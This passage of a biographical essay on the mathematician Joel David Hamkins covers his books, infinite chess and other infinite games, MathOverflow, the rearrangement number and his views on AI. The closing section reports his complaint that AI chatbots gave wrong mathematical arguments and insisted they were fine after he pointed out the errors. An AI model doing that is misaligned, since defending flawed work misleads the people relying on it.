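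His treatment of structuralism is a good example. Structuralists hold that a mathematical object is nothing more than its role in a structure. The number 2, for instance, is just whatever comes third in the sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on. The complex numbers are a problem for this view because i and −i are different numbers that play the same role. If one swaps them throughout, every true equation about sums and products remains true. Hamkins points out that mathematicians normally obtain such a structure from a richer one in which every object has its own role. For example, they can build the complex numbers as pairs of real numbers, where i is (0, 1) and −i is (0, −1), and then ignore the coordinates. A structuralist may still object that the richer structure is not the one under discussion.

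This arrangement suits readers who like mathematics and want to know why philosophers care about it. It is less suitable for readers who want a long debate, such as the one between platonists and nominalists (who deny that numbers exist), in one place.

### The Book of Infinity

His fourth book, *The Book of Infinity*, is for a wider audience. According to Penguin Random House, its twenty-five self-contained chapters cover subjects including Zeno's paradoxes, Hilbert's hotel, infinitesimals, the continuum hypothesis and puzzles about what people know. The company's listing gave a publication date of 25 August 2026 and a price of $75 for the 400-page paperback, a textbook price. The book has almost certainly appeared, on or near that date, because Hamkins was calling it "my new book" by 9 September in *Potential versus Actual Infinity* (2026) and referred to its chapter 11 on 28 October in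 *What is infinity?* (2026).

Hamkins also writes about topics other than infinity. In an extract titled *Why Human Giants Defy the Laws of Physics*, he retells an argument that Galileo published in 1638. The strength of a wooden beam depends on the area of its cross-section. A beam ten times as large in every direction is therefore 100 times as strong, but a load enlarged in the same way weighs 1,000 times as much. If the small beam could only just carry its load, the large one can carry only a tenth of the enlarged load. At some size, a beam cannot hold up even its own weight. Bones have the same limits, so a giant with human proportions would collapse, and elephants need thicker legs for their size than dogs do. Hamkins then applies the argument in reverse to people six inches tall, who could carry several people their own size but would find water very sticky.

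The chapter on potential and actual infinity is closer to his research. In the lecture based on it, Hamkins notes that Euclid has an axiom that a line can always be extended, which would make no sense if lines were already infinite. He also discusses how Archimedes found the area between a parabola and a straight line. Archimedes fitted the largest possible triangle, of area T, into the region. Two smaller triangles fit into the gaps and together add T/4, four more add T/16, and so on. A modern mathematician would sum the infinite series to get 4T/3. Archimedes used only finitely many terms, showing that if one stops at any stage and adds a third of the last term, the total is exactly 4T/3. After two terms, for instance, T + T/4 + T/12 = 4T/3. The total area of the triangles therefore comes as close to 4T/3 as one likes, and he could rule out every other value for the area of the region.

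In August, Hamkins (2026) announced a prize for "Excellence in exposition of mathematics to a popular audience" in *Alternative Fields Medal, awarded August 2026*. The prize is not the Fields Medal, which the International Mathematical Union gives to mathematicians under 40 for research.

Hamkins lists four more books in preparation, with their page counts so far: *A Panorama of Logic* (425); *Infinite Games, Frivolities of the Gods* (376); *The Surreal Numbers* (172); and *Ten Proofs of Gödel Incompleteness* (129). *The Surreal Numbers* is about John Conway's number system, which contains all the real numbers, the ordinals and infinitesimals. *Ten Proofs* is on the subject that first drew him in. He recalls in University College, Oxford's *Profile* that as an undergraduate he was captivated by Gödel's theorem that any axioms we can describe for mathematics leave some truths unprovable.

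### Infinite chess and game values

The book on infinite games draws on research Hamkins began at CUNY and continued at Oxford. Infinite chess uses the ordinary pieces on a board with no edges, so pawns never promote. A game that goes on forever is a draw. A position may contain infinitely many pieces, and the usual question is whether White can force checkmate from it.

In ordinary chess problems White has to mate in, say, three moves. On an infinite board this count has to continue into the ordinals. The value of a position measures how far White is from winning, and three rules determine it:

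- If Black is already checkmated, the value is 0.
- If it is White's turn, take the smallest value that White can move to and add 1.
- If it is Black's turn and all his legal moves lead to positions with values, take the smallest ordinal that is at least as large as all of those values.

A mate in three has value 3. White can force a win exactly when the position has a value. White's best move always lowers the value, and Black's moves cannot raise it. Since ordinals cannot decrease forever, the game must end. If a position has no value, Black can keep it that way and avoid losing.

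Infinite values arise when Black has infinitely many moves to choose from. Suppose it is Black's turn and he can delay mate only by sliding a rook along an empty column, and that if the rook stops n squares away, White needs exactly n more moves. Once Black has moved, the value is the finite number n. Before he moves, the value must be at least as large as every n, so it is ω, the first infinite ordinal. At that point White is sure to win but cannot promise to do so within any particular number of moves, because if she promised a thousand, Black would slide the rook 1,001 squares. This cannot happen on an ordinary board, where Black never has infinitely many moves.

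Larger ordinals correspond to more elaborate delays. With value ω+5, White makes five moves before Black has to choose a number. With value ω+ω, Black chooses a number, and after that many moves he chooses another. With value ω², Black first chooses how many of these numbers he will get to pick.

In *The Mate-in-n Problem of Infinite Chess Is Decidable* (2012), Dan Brumleve, Hamkins and Philipp Schlicht gave an algorithm that takes any position with finitely many pieces and any number n, and determines whether White can force mate within n moves. They translated the question into a statement about the coordinates of the pieces, because a computer cannot try every move when a single rook may have infinitely many. For example, a bishop can travel between (a, b) and (c, d) if a + d = b + c or a + b = c + d and nothing is in the way. The translation uses addition and comparison but not multiplication.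 Mojżesz Presburger had shown in 1929 that an algorithm can decide all such statements, which is impossible once multiplication is allowed.

The algorithm does not determine whether White can win at all. For a position of value ω with Black to move, the answer to "mate in n?" is No for every n, even though White wins. The 2012 paper left the more general question open.

In *Transfinite Game Values in Infinite Chess* (2014), C. D. A. Evans and Hamkins asked how large the values can get. There are only countably many squares, so Black has at most countably many moves, and every value is therefore a countable ordinal. They showed that every countable ordinal occurs on a three-dimensional board by building a branching tree out of chess pieces. Black survives by climbing the tree, choosing a branch at each fork, and White mates him when he reaches the end of a branch. If the tree has no infinite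 branch, White eventually wins, and choosing a suitable tree gives any countable value. The third dimension provides room for the branches.

On a flat board they found positions with values up to ω³, and in 2017 Evans, Hamkins and Perlmutter reached ω⁴.

The 2014 paper also contains a position that is a draw in general but a win for White if both players must follow computer programs. The tree in this position has infinite branches, so Black can climb forever, but no program can find such a branch.

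### Draughts, Hex and Wordle

Hamkins and Leonessi then switched to a different game, draughts (checkers), and proved in *Transfinite game values in infinite draughts* (2022) that every countable ordinal is the value of some position on an infinite flat board.

In ordinary Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect one pair of opposite sides. The game cannot end in a draw, and the first player can always win with perfect play. An infinite board has no sides, so each player instead tries to build an unbroken chain of stones that runs off to infinity in both of that player's directions. Hamkins and Leonessi showed in *Infinite Hex is a draw* (2023) that, starting from an empty board, either player can stop the other from winning.

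They also showed that infinite values never occur in Hex. Some positions already contain most of an infinite chain, so a player, say Red, may need only a few more stones to win. Suppose it is Blue's turn and every move leaves Red with a win in finitely many moves. After any one of these moves, Red's winning play uses only a finite region of the board. If Blue instead places a stone outside that region, Red can play there as before, since one fewer blue stone in the region can only help her. So every move outside the region loses at least as quickly as the original move. That leaves only finitely many moves to check, and the one that loses most slowly sets a finite limit on how long Blue can last. The argument works for any game of this type in which stones stay where the players put them. It fails in chess because a rook that has moved far away can still affect play.

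In *Infinite Wordle and the mastermind numbers* (2023), Hamkins considered Wordle, the game of guessing a hidden word, with infinitely long words and any string of letters allowed as a guess. With an alphabet of 26 letters, 26 guesses are always enough. The player can guess all a's, which reveals every place where an a belongs, then all b's, and so on. After 25 guesses, any remaining places must be z's, so the 26th guess is correct. Mastermind, where the player guesses a hidden row of colours and learns only how many are right, is much harder with an infinite row and infinitely many colours. If no colour may repeat, the player needs uncountably many guesses, and ZFC does not determine which uncountable number is enough.

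## Writing online: MathOverflow, Substack and comments on AI

Hamkins has written since 2009 on MathOverflow, a website where research mathematicians answer one another's questions. Some of his papers began with questions there, and one question got him interested in infinite chess. He also runs a blog and publishes draft chapters of his books in his weekly newsletter.

### MathOverflow

Graduate students and postdocs at Berkeley launched MathOverflow in September 2009. According to the Simons Foundation's *The Global Math Commons* (2011), its founder, Anton Geraschenko, took the idea from Stack Overflow, a similar site for programmers. Questions must be at research level and specific enough to have an answer, and moderators may delete off-topic posts, such as homework or open-ended debate.

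Readers vote on questions and answers, and their votes earn the writer "reputation points". Under the rules of 2011, an upvote added 10 points and a downvote subtracted 2. A writer gained another 15 if the asker accepted the answer. A user with 3,000 points could vote to close a question, and one with 10,000 could use some of the moderators' tools.

By May 2011 Hamkins had more than 38,000 points, the most of any user. He joked to friends that he was "the most reputable mathematician in the world", and told the Simons Foundation that everyone on the site knew its badges were absurd but found them motivating. He posted his 1,000th answer in January 2014. David Roberts, a moderator, noted in *We have our first user with more than 200K reputation!* that Hamkins passed 200,000 points in late November 2022, after 1,746 answers and 93 questions. That is about 109 points a post, or roughly eleven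 favourable votes. He had over 246,000 points by the end of 2025. According to his CV, he has held first place since 2010 and has written more than 2,000 posts.

This total depends on stamina and an early start as well as on quality. The mathematician Gil Kalai gave a better indication of the quality on his blog in January 2014, when he counted Hamkins among a few contributors whose answers together draw "coherent deep pictures for these areas that you probably cannot find anywhere else".

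Hamkins said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he was at first one of the few people answering logic questions on MathOverflow. Few people were asking them either, but questions about groups or analysis often turned out to involve the axiom of choice or the continuum hypothesis. To answer one, he had to learn enough of the other subject to see where the logic came in, and he says this made him grow enormously as a mathematician. On his profile page, he says he writes mainly for the wider community and only secondarily for the person who asked. He also cares more about whether a question leads to interesting mathematics than whether it fits the rules, which puts him slightly at odds with the site's founders, who were strict about what belonged there.

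One question Hamkins answered was whether the analysis taught in universities is really about the definable numbers, meaning those that some description singles out. He thinks a common argument against this, which he calls the "math tea" argument, is wrong. The argument is that there are uncountably many real numbers but only countably many descriptions, because each description is a finite string of symbols, so most real numbers have no description. Carrying out this argument inside a universe of sets requires a list there that matches each description with the number it defines, and the language of set theory cannot in general express that relation for all descriptions at once.

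Hamkins, David Linetsky and Jonas Reitz showed in *Pointwise definable models of set theory* (2013) that the conclusion can fail as well. They proved that every countable model of ZFC has an extension in which every set, and therefore every real number, has a definition. Such an extension has only countably many real numbers when viewed from outside. But it does not contain a list of all of them, so they are uncountable within it, as Cantor's theorem requires.

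Mathematicians continued to work on the question about infinite chess. Hamkins told the Lex Fridman Podcast that they have since gone beyond his value of ω⁴ and now know that every countable ordinal is the value of some position.

### The rearrangement number

Another question on the site led to a six-author paper about infinite sums such as 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which converges to about 0.693. If every term were positive, the total would grow without limit, so this series converges only because its positive and negative terms offset each other. Mathematicians call such a series conditionally convergent. A series that still converges when every term is made positive is absolutely convergent, and reordering its terms never changes its sum.

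Bernhard Riemann showed in the 1850s that the terms of a conditionally convergent series can be rearranged to give any sum. To get 2, for instance, one adds positive terms until the total passes 2, then negative terms until it drops below 2, and keeps alternating. The total overshoots by less and less because the terms shrink towards zero.

Riemann's method produces a different reordering for each series. Michael Hardy, a mathematician at Hamline University, asked on MathOverflow whether a limited collection of reorderings could work for all conditionally convergent series. For each such series, the collection would need at least one reordering that changes its sum or makes it diverge. Any convergent series that kept its sum under every reordering in the collection would then have to converge absolutely. The rearrangement number is the size of the smallest such collection.

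Several people posted partial answers, including Hamkins and other future co-authors. *The Rearrangement Number* (Blass, Brendle and colleagues, 2016) then gave a systematic account. The *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society* published the paper in 2020, with Hardy as one of the authors. The collection of all reorderings works and is the same size as the set of real numbers, so the rearrangement number is at most that large.

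It is also uncountable. Given any countable list of reorderings, we can build a conditionally convergent series whose sum none of them changes. We start with any conditionally convergent series and put long runs of zeros between its terms. We place each term so far after the previous one that none of the first few reorderings on the list can bring it in front. This is always possible, because a reordering moves only finitely many terms ahead of any given term. We take more of the list into account at each step, so each reordering on the list disturbs the order of only finitely many non-zero terms and the sum stays the same.

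If the continuum hypothesis holds, the rearrangement number is therefore the size of the set of real numbers. If it fails, ZFC does not determine the answer. Blass and colleagues used forcing to show that the rearrangement number can be smaller than the size of the set of real numbers. Roughly, they start with a universe that has a great many real numbers and add new reorderings one after another, each of which disrupts every conditionally convergent series existing so far. After ℵ₁ steps, where ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable size, every conditionally convergent series in the final universe is disrupted by one of these reorderings. So ℵ₁ reorderings are enough, although there are many more real numbers than that.

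The authors also asked what happens if the disruption must be of a particular kind. A rearranged series might converge to a new sum, diverge to infinity, or oscillate without settling. Requiring oscillation does not call for a larger collection. Given a reordering that changes the sum from s to t, one can build a mixed reordering that has used exactly the same terms as the original series at infinitely many points, and as the rearranged series at infinitely many others. Its running total keeps returning close to s and then close to t, so the series oscillates. Adding one mixed reordering for each member of an infinite collection does not increase the collection's size.

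The reverse problem has a more definite answer. Some divergent series converge when their terms are reordered. A collection that contains a suitable reordering for each such series must be as large as the set of real numbers, whether or not CH holds.

A student in a first analysis course can understand Hardy's question without knowing any set theory, but its answer varies from one universe of sets to another. Brendle, Brian and Hamkins later studied a related quantity in *The subseries number* (2019), leaving out terms of the series instead of reordering them.

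### The blog and Infinitely More

Hamkins's blog, *Mathematics and Philosophy of the Infinite*, contains several hundred posts. A typical post announces a new paper or talk, with its abstract and a link. Readers can comment underneath, and Blass and colleagues directed their readers there for discussion of the rearrangement number. His most popular posts have been in the series Math for Kids, which describes mathematical activities for children. According to his CV, some had tens of thousands of views within days, and several reached the front pages of Reddit and Hacker News.

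Since January 2023, Hamkins has published much of his expository writing in *Infinitely More*, a Substack newsletter. According to his CV, it has about 10,000 subscribers, 140 weekly essays and 800,000 views. Many of the essays are draft chapters of his books. Subscribers could read parts of *The Book of Infinity* long before it came out in 2026, and he has also been serialising three of the books he is preparing.

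In an essay on finite games in *Infinitely More*, Hamkins asks whether the fundamental theorem of finite games holds for tactics. The theorem covers two-player games that always end after finitely many moves, with no chance and no hidden information. It states that either one player has a strategy that always wins, or both have strategies that guarantee at least a draw. One proves this by working backwards from the final positions, whose results are known. An earlier position is a win for the player to move if some move reaches a position that is a win for that player, a loss if every move leads to a win for the opponent, and a draw otherwise. Repeating this eventually gives a result for the opening position.

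A strategy can depend on all the earlier moves in a game, whereas a tactic depends only on the current position. The difference matters when the board does not show the whole history. Suppose Black says "zero" or "one", and White wins by repeating the word. White has an obvious winning strategy, but if the board looks the same after either word, no tactic can win, because it would give the same reply to both. Chess is partly like this, since a player may claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time, and the pieces on the board do not show how often it has occurred.

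The surreal numbers, the subject of another of the serialised books, all come from one rule of John Conway's. Given two sets of existing numbers, with everything in the left set smaller than everything in the right set, the rule creates a new number between them. At the start there are no numbers, so both sets are empty, and the rule gives 0. With 0 on the left and nothing on the right, it gives 1. With 0 on the left and 1 on the right, it gives 1/2. Once all the whole numbers exist, putting 0, 1, 2 and so on in the left set and nothing in the right set gives the infinite number ω. With 0 in the left set and 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on in the right set, the rule gives an infinitesimal.

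Hamkins has done research on the same numbers. In talks at Kobe and Notre Dame in the autumn of 2025, he argued that the theory of surreal arithmetic is "bi-interpretable" with set theory, meaning that one can translate each into the other and back without losing anything. For this to work, the theory has to track the stage at which each number appears. Addition, multiplication and order are not enough on their own, because Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide every statement about them in number systems of this kind, and no algorithm can do the same for set theory.

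### Podcasts

Hamkins's CV lists fifteen interviews between 2013 and 2025, mostly for podcasts or video channels. Theodor Nenu, later his co-author on the history of the halting problem, interviewed him for the first episode of *Philosophical Trials* in 2020. In 2023 Hamkins discussed the liar paradox and the multiverse with the philosopher Graham Priest on Robinson Erhardt's podcast. His conversation with Lex Fridman, released on 31 December 2025, lasted nearly four hours and had 250,000 views in its first week.

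Much of that conversation covered subjects from his books, but he also defended a less familiar claim, that people understand the existence of abstract objects better than that of physical ones. If somebody asks what it means for a steam locomotive to exist physically, the natural reply is that it exists in the physical world, which only repeats the question. In his view, each discovery in physics has made physical existence more mysterious, as solid matter turned out to consist of atoms, atoms of smaller particles, and particles of something described by clouds of probability. By contrast, one can say exactly what the empty set is, and saying more makes it clearer. A sceptic could answer that this explains what the empty set would be like if it existed, but doesn't settle whether it does.

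### Comments on AI

Besides teaching his Notre Dame course on computability and AI, Hamkins has discussed AI in interviews. The Barcelona newspaper *La Vanguardia* published an interview with him by Lluís Amiguet on 22 March 2023, under a headline that translates as "Artificial intelligence is imperfect; so is human intelligence". On the Lex Fridman Podcast at the end of 2025, he spoke about his own use of AI and distinguished current systems from those that might come later. He said of using current systems for mathematics, "I haven't found it helpful at all, basically zero." He had tried several, including paid models, and said they typically gave him wrong arguments, then insisted the arguments were fine after he pointed out the error. He said he would refuse to talk again to a person who behaved like that. He did find AI "amazingly powerful and helpful" for programming and for making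 images.

He knew that mathematicians he greatly respected had found the same systems useful, and he allowed that he might be using them badly. But he wondered whether the ideas in those cases had really come from the mathematicians. His main worry was that a language model is designed to produce something that sounds like a proof, rather than an actual proof. He had fooled himself in a similar way as an undergraduate, when he typed his homework with LaTeX, the typesetting system used for mathematics books. It looked so professional that he stopped checking it properly and got terrible grades. He made an exception for AI that works with Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

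AI has since produced a good deal of the mathematics he doubted it could. By July 2026, people using Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, disproving a long-standing claim in algebra for those cases. In November, an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, and an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared the same month. It is no longer plausible that these systems can only imitate the look of a proof. Hamkins's advice to distrust an argument that merely looks right still makes sense, and accepting two of these results is consistent with it. Terence Tao observed in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify. Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that Lean had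 certified the proof of his conjecture and that human experts had read and understood it.
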